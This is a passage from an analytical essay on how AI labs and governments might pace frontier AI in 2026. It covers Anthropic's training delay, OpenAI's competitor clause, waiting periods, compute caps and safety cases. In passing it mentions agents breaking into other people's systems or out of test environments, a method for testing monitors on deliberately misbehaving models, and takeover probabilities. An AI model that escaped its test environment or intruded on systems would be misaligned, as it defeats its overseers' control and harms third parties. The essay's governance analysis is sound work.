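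Amodei's position on the law has moved back towards the 2023 rule. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wants the authorities to block models that pass certain capability thresholds if their safety and security have not improved to match. This is close to what Anthropic used to require of itself, but it would also bind the company's rivals, which fits its stated reason for the rewrite.

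Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, describes a 37-page draft bill that the company had promoted in Congress and that leaked in October. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A model that could help a novice make a weapon might meet every capability threshold in this field without anyone being able to show that an attack was imminent.

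### OpenAI's competitor clause

If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to reduce the safeguards it requires in that area. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

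The argument for the clause is that safeguards achieve less when a dangerous user can switch to another company's model. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival with an equally capable model stops 20%. Most serious attackers will use the rival's model, so lowering OpenAI's figure to 60% might add little to the total risk. But the weaker the rival's safeguards, the easier it is for OpenAI to meet the condition about overall risk. In this example, its promise to keep stronger safeguards than the rival would only require it to stop slightly more than 20% of attempts.

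The clause can apply even if no rival has been reckless. Models that anyone can download are hard to safeguard because users can remove their protections, and they trail closed models by about four months on average, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (2026). OpenAI first treated a model as High for biology in July 2025. If the average held for biology, comparable open models would have arrived around November 2025, and OpenAI could have argued since then that the clause applied. It does not seem to have done so. Having to announce any use of the clause may be discouraging OpenAI from using it, in which case the announcement requirement is the most useful of the conditions.

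Anthropic's current rule is looser than OpenAI's in one respect. Anthropic can end its delay once a rival catches up, even if the rival's safeguards are excellent, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only if the rival's safeguards are worse.

### Do thresholds move as models approach them?

In the earliest example, Anthropic narrowed its security requirements for ASL-3 a few days before the ASL-3 announcement of May 2025, and then met the easier standard. Greenblatt pointed out that the requirements no longer covered theft by some employees who already had access to the systems that handle model weights.

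In 2026 Anthropic also dropped its entry-level researcher threshold, within months of finding it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached it. The April definition of acceleration, the May rewording of CB-2 and the July baseline for acceleration also seem to have made thresholds harder to reach. Anthropic disclosed the last two among the policy changes in its August risk report.

The timing of these changes proves little, because Anthropic went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 in about five months, and almost any crossing that year would have come soon after a revision. Their direction is more suspicious, because all three raised a threshold. If Anthropic had only been correcting random drafting errors, each change would have been about as likely to lower a threshold as to raise it, and the chance of all three raising one would have been about one in eight. That is a reason to look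 closely at the changes, but three cases are too few to settle whether Anthropic was only correcting errors.

Anthropic's handling of the acceleration threshold is also evidence against the charge. It declared the threshold met nine days before its shares began trading, although it could have used the stricter July wording to argue that its pace had not yet doubled. OpenAI rated Astra Critical two days before starting to release it, when a lower rating would have been more convenient.

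Anthropic seems to have loosened the consequences more than the thresholds. Reaching the acceleration threshold did not trigger the pause that the 2023 policy would have required if safeguards were missing. A company has less reason to move a threshold when crossing it has few consequences, so Anthropic's willingness to declare that it had crossed this one is weaker evidence of good faith than it would have been in 2023.

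The claim that the early thresholds were badly drawn is partly right, since nobody had written such rules before and several of the terms turned out to be unusable. That is a good reason to improve the definitions, but not to let a company by itself choose the new wording just as a model approaches a threshold. As with JPMorgan's risk model, the company could apply the old and new wording side by side for six months, publish both results and follow the stricter one. If the old wording was unusable, the published results would show it.

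Whether a company achieves much by pausing alone depends on why it pauses. According to a Fudan University summary, apparently of Anthropic's June 2026 report, Anthropic wanted any pause to cover well-resourced laboratories in several countries, with checks that each had stopped. That condition makes sense if the pause is meant to give governments time, because the rest of the field would use that time to catch up with a company that paused alone. It is much less convincing if the company is pausing to fix its own security or to stop its agents from breaking into other people's systems. Most of the pauses in 2026 were for reasons like these, and OpenAI and Anthropic made them unilaterally.

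### Two frameworks

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Mowshowitz complains that the company has one version for the law and another "for real." He is right that there are two documents, but Anthropic had announced the arrangement in December 2025, in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, and said that its voluntary policy might go further than the law or differ from it.

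Calvin makes the more serious accusation that the legal version is weaker and contains nothing binding about how Anthropic uses models internally. This matters most for AI research thresholds, because automated research happens inside the company. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, but the developer can do this without setting any limit. Anthropic may therefore be complying even if Calvin is right, in which case his objection applies equally to the law.

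Keeping two documents reduces what California can enforce. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, the state could not fine it for failing to follow its legal framework. The state could still act if the company made a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, including in a risk report.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misaligned behaviour that its framework required at the High cyber level. OpenAI replied that it needed those protections only for models that could also act independently over long periods, but admitted that its wording was ambiguous. The dispute helps explain why a company would want a modest legal document. If California made companies use a single document, they would probably cut their voluntary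 promises to match the legal minimum. It would do better to specify in law which limits on internal use a framework must contain.

### What outsiders could confirm about the November delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more, so that it could first work on security and alignment. He said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

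Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, two weeks before it declared the acceleration threshold met. It wrote that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining of a new frontier model for more than a month, to protect its weights and other secrets from theft. The timing makes it unlikely that the declaration caused the delay.

Tech Trenches treats the two announcements as the same delay, and they probably are, since six weeks is "more than a month" and both concern a new frontier model. However, the prospectus cited only security, while Amodei also cited alignment, and NDTV took the filing to mean that Anthropic had already paused training for over a month. Anthropic may have delayed once and later explained the delay more fully, or it may have delayed twice. It could settle this by publishing the original start date and when it changed that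 date.

The prospectus is still the best public evidence of a delay. A false statement to investors can lead to lawsuits and penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. But the filing gives no exact dates, and "November to January" could mean a delay of anywhere from about one month to three.

An outsider could not check the delay by watching data centres, because Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research (Mynavi News, 2026) and the chips that would have trained the new model may be busy with other work. An auditor would need internal schedules from before October, records of the chips reserved for the run, and messages to the staff due to start it. The METR team inside Anthropic could probably get these. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) suggests rules modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires managers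 of American public companies to assess their financial controls and often requires an independent auditor to check them. Under such rules, an auditor could routinely confirm a training delay.

How much Anthropic gave up by delaying is also hard to judge. If its research is running at twice its old pace, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a three-month delay would have before. More than 80% of the company's revenue last quarter came from models less than six months old, so a late model could be expensive. But smaller experiments continue during the delay and may improve the eventual run. WSOC-TV reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day regardless of the delay.

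Some of what Anthropic did during the delay would be easier to check than the delay itself. It is moving more than 100 of its 5,300 staff, about 2%, to safety and security work, after moving dozens in previous months. It also reports fixing more than 18,000 security problems. An auditor could verify both numbers, but the number of fixes means little unless readers also know how serious the problems were and how many remain.

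Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, but he did not say what would satisfy it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company has separately promised a policy on the pace of AI development by that date. If Anthropic used that policy to publish its conditions for starting the run, and let METR report whether it had met them, outsiders could check the end of this delay, though they could not check its beginning.

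## Choosing what a trigger sets off, and limits that need less measurement

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next training run, and he and OpenAI's leaders each proposed limits for the whole industry. Both proposals depend on judging how capable a model is and whether its safeguards are good enough, and outsiders have struggled to measure either. Other proposals limit things that are easier to count, such as the days since a model finished training or the chips a company uses for research.

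| Limit | What someone has to measure | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Block a model whose safety lags behind its ability | Capability and safeguards | Whether the safeguards match the capability |
| Cap how far AI may exceed people | Capability, and how well people can monitor the model | How far is too far |
| Move resources out of risky research | Capability or research speed, and where the resources went | Which research is risky |
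| Make a new model wait before it helps to build the next | Days since training ended | Which models must wait, and which work counts |
| Cap the compute in a training run | Operations used in training | Little, once someone has set the number |
| Cap the share of compute that goes to research | Chip-hours for each use | Which research improves capabilities |
| Cap the risk each company may create | The probability of a catastrophe | Almost everything |

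### Blocking a model until its safety catches up

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would test the models, and evaluators embedded in the companies would check safety work. Companies would have to wait before using a new model to help improve later ones. The authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Companies that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm they caused through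 carelessness.

The last principle requires the authorities to compare capabilities with safeguards, which are very different things. Suppose a new model succeeds at 40% of attempted break-ins, up from 20%, while its misuse filters let through 5% of such requests instead of 10%. A malicious customer's chance of success is 2% per attempt with either model, so the safeguards seem to have kept up against customers. But a thief who stole the new model's weights would face no filters, and would succeed twice as often as with the old model.

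Amodei also wants the government to be able to block any model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public, through a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so weak. Lifland still supports the power, because otherwise companies would weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz also supports mandatory testing, but wants Amodei to explain how the tests would be enforced.

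In an essay on OpenAI's website, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose "evolving limits" on how smart AI may become relative to people. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. As Reece (2026) notes in *Today's AI safety posts*, Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, and Altman and Brockman with how much smarter than people it becomes.

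A limit set relative to human ability needs a measure that can score both people and AI. Perplexity, OpenAI's preferred measure, is poorly suited to this because even fairly small language models predict the next word better than people do, as Redwood Research found in 2022. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests. It wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing. Testers could estimate monitorability by training models to misbehave in known ways and counting how often the monitors detect the misbehavior.

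Altman and Brockman do not say where the first threshold should be or who should enforce it. Pachocki had proposed similar common limits eight days earlier, also without a value or start date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. But OpenAI has decided to publish its own perplexity figures over time, which outsiders will be able to compare with any proposed value.

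IFP's plan would redirect work instead of stopping it. When AI passed a threshold, the plan would move resources from risky automated research to safety work and AI applications. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan write that with the right preparation, the country might manage the risks while AI advances faster and spreads more widely than it does today.

Because redirecting chips costs less than leaving them idle, more false alarms would be acceptable under the plan. If a halt is worthwhile at a 5% probability of a crossing, redirecting resources would be worthwhile at about 1%, provided it cost a fifth as much and prevented the same harm. But it would probably prevent less harm, because some risky research could continue. Someone would also have to check that the resources had moved, which requires much the same accounts as a compute cap.

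### Making a new model wait

Under a waiting period, a company may train a new model but may not immediately use it to improve its successors. Amodei suggests an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. The delay gives human researchers time to study the new model before it does that work.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. It starts when training ends and applies to any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", in Amodei's words, quoted by Reece. During this period, staff may use the model for safety and security research if Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. The Straits Times reports that the company may lengthen the period later and has separately delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

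A 14-day wait is easy to measure, but someone has to decide which models advance the frontier. Suppose a model must wait if it scores at least five points higher on Epoch's index than the company's previous model. At 15 points a year, a company that trained an improved model every three months would gain 3.75 points each time, so none of its models would have to wait. The rule would work better if it compared each model with the last one that had to wait, because every second model would then exceed the threshold.

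The end of training is also open to dispute, because developers often keep improving a model after its main training run. A company could start the waiting period with an early version, improve the model for two months and then start using a much stronger version as soon as the period ended. An agency could prevent this by restarting the period after any substantial improvement, but it would have to define "substantial".

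The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a simpler rule based on age. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. An auditor would not have to compare models' capabilities. But the rule would also bar a new model that was cheaper than an old one but no smarter. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) describes a version that allows any model no more capable than those the company had trained by the cutoff date. This version would allow the cheaper model, but an auditor would again have to compare capabilities.

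Auditors would still have to judge from what a model did whether it was helping with AI research. An exemption for safety makes this harder, because training a model to notice its own mistakes could make it both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project would like exemptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

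Lifland estimates how much a waiting period would delay two milestones. The first is AI that is as good as the best human AI researchers and fully automates their work. The second is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to full research automation | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
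| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians from wide distributions. The estimate for the longer period assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental model improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous. The delays would be shorter if small updates were exempt, as they seem to be in Amodei's proposal. The estimate for the shorter period assumes that the period stays in force throughout the acceleration, but Anthropic has only begun an experiment.

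Even on those assumptions, Amodei's rule would delay the first milestone by about the length of the waiting period, which is modest but useful. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run achieves less. By the same modelling, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low.

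A waiting period has more effect as research gets faster. If a company takes 20 weeks to produce a new generation of models, a 14-day wait covers a tenth of that time. If it takes four weeks, the same wait covers half. At that pace, a 75-day wait would keep the newest two generations out of research. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could also accept such a rule, since they would expect it to be a small burden.

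The nine-month rule is much stricter. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks less than a fifth as long as the newest model can. A 75-day-old model can handle tasks about 60% as long, and a 14-day-old model can handle tasks about 91% as long.

### Limits on training compute

A regulator can calculate the compute in a training run before the run begins. For a standard language model, the number of operations is roughly

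operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and the tokens are the pieces of text it is trained on. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is above the threshold of 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act but below the 10²⁶ in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. None of these laws stops a company from training a model above its threshold. A developer that passes the EU threshold must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents, although it can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. In California, the threshold helps determine which developers the law covers, and the heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. President Biden's 2023 executive order also required companies to report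 models above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty that would use compute as an actual limit. The treaty, to be led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute as the ban would allow. The treaty would also move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the ban. To hide a large training run, someone would therefore have to link many small clusters or conceal a big one.

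Compute limits leave little room for argument once someone has set the number, because one can check whether a run exceeds 10²⁴ operations by counting them. But a fixed limit weakens as algorithms improve. Epoch's estimate of algorithmic progress implies that in two years, a run at the limit would achieve as much as a run 3 to 40 times as large would today. A regulator who wanted to hold capability steady would have to lower the limit at the same rate, without knowing the rate precisely. MIRI's draft deals with this partly by restricting research into more efficient algorithms. That would keep the limit effective for longer, but inspectors would have to judge what researchers were working on, which is much harder than counting operations.

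A compute limit also applies equally to harmless and dangerous training runs of the same size, and it misses improvements made after training. These faults matter less in the EU and California, where passing the threshold only brings more scrutiny. False alarms do far more harm if the threshold bans training outright.

### Limits on a company's research compute

A cap can instead apply to the share of a company's compute used to make its models more capable. The AI Futures Project suggested in August that companies should have to devote at least 70% of their compute to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. Setting the customers' share at 100% would amount to a pause, which the group proposes as a stopgap while the government prepares something better.

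In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a looser cap of 15% on capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in AI capabilities driven by automated research, by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up a more lasting arrangement.

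On the plan's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how an auditor could check the share. For each job, the company logs the type of work, the user, the chips and hours, the model and the data. It then publishes the totals, which an independent auditor verifies. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method would not hold up against a company with a strong reason to cheat, but they think extra checks could limit the error to about 6%.

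If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. If it means 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be below 16%. Either would be far more precise than METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A company could stay within the cap and still defeat its purpose. It could sell computing to a customer that used the company's models to generate training data and sold the data back. Or it could train its next model on the records of what its models did for customers. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data. It also warns that companies could generate data before the limits began.

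The boundary between safety and capabilities research is harder to enforce. For the safety share, the AI Futures Project avoids drawing the line by requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code. A company that did capabilities research under the safety label would pay for all of it and share the benefits with its competitors. But companies might keep their best models and methods out of the published work, making the safety research less useful. The group would therefore start with a share of about 5%, so that little would be lost if all of it went to capabilities, and raise the share as the rules improved.

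A cap on a share also weakens over time if the total keeps growing. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research before the cap. Capping this share at 15% reduces its research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute triples every year, its research compute returns to the old level after about 16 months. The company would still be far behind where it would have been without a cap, but a regulator who wanted research to stay slow would have to keep lowering the percentage.

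A waiting period may be simpler to write than a compute cap, but it is not much simpler to enforce, because hidden chips would defeat both. A company could tell auditors that its new model was idle while running it on machines they didn't know about. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, concludes that nearly any restriction on what goes into AI research needs verified compute accounts.

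Lifland and Dean think caps are about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, as AI does more of the work and generations get shorter. They think the two are close enough in merit that supporters should push for whichever is more politically feasible.

### Compute caps or safety cases

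The main alternative to a cap is safety-case-based pacing, which lets a company go as fast as it likes if it can show that its work is safe enough. Amodei's proposal to block models whose safety lags behind their capability is similar. In August, the AI Futures Project called well-run safety-case pacing its ideal system, but by December Lifland preferred compute caps for the time being.

Supporters of safety cases assume that somebody can judge the risk well enough. In the AI Futures Project's example, outside assessors estimate the probability that each company's work will lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government limits it to about 1% a month. With three companies at that limit, the combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. The group calls this enormously high, but thinks even 1% a month might be very hard to achieve. Experience could not show whether the assessors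 were right until it was too late. A year without catastrophe would be weak evidence, because the chance of one would be 89% if a single company's true risk were 1% a month and 69% if it were 3%.

A second premise is about when extra time is most valuable. A fixed cap gains most of its time while models are still relatively weak. Safety cases would slow companies more as the danger grew, when more capable models could also help with safety research. The argument for acting earlier is that rivals cannot steal or copy a model that has not been built. A government that waited might also change its mind, or agree that AI had reached a milestone only after it had passed a more dangerous one.

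Supporters also expect safety cases to give companies better incentives than a cap, which gives careful and careless companies the same allowance. With a safety case, a company could earn permission to continue by choosing a safer but more expensive design, or by withdrawing a model it had caught misbehaving. But companies would press the assessors to find their models safe. The assessors would also be estimating near-term risk, so companies might neglect research that would reduce risk only in the long run.

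People also disagree about how much discretion to give the government. Officials could use a risk assessment to punish a company they disliked, and the bias would be hard to prove. A compute cap applies to every company equally, and an official who took a bribe to ignore a breach would leave clearer evidence, because records would show how much compute the company had used.

Caps look like the better choice for the next year or two, mainly because auditors can check them and no assessor has a track record of estimating the probability of catastrophe. That could change if assessors showed they could predict smaller failures, such as how often agents would break out of their test environments. A regulator could then let companies with strong safety cases exceed the cap.

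### What China would do

LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* raises an objection that applies to all of these limits. If the United States paused and China did not, the danger might come from Chinese models instead, which would catch up with and eventually surpass American ones. The United States could respond by slowing China down too, and Amodei proposes export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It could also make a deal with China.

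Another reply is that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if its companies could not distill American models and copy methods that American companies had already shown to work. If American companies lost 12 months and China kept its present pace, China would end up five or six months ahead. If China lost all the gains from following them, it would still be a month or two behind. The truth is probably in between, since American companies would keep releasing models, only more slowly. A year therefore seems close to the longest the United States could delay on its own without losing its lead, whereas the two months from Amodei's waiting period would leave it ahead on either assumption.

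ChinaTalk is more optimistic, concluding that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead under compute restrictions, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than the share suggests. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up even if American companies halted completely. It also says those companies are far from able to protect their models against a determined state. Slowing down while improving security could therefore leave the United States with a larger lead than racing to build a model that China then steals.

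Amodei and Lifland disagree more fundamentally about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very low would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

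If Lifland is right, no domestic limit is sufficient, and the measurements have to work in countries that may try to evade them. The AI Futures Project expects embedded auditors and legal penalties to be enough for American companies. For a treaty, it wants hardware checks, such as devices that monitor network connections between chips, because a government could tamper with its own data centres or build secret ones.
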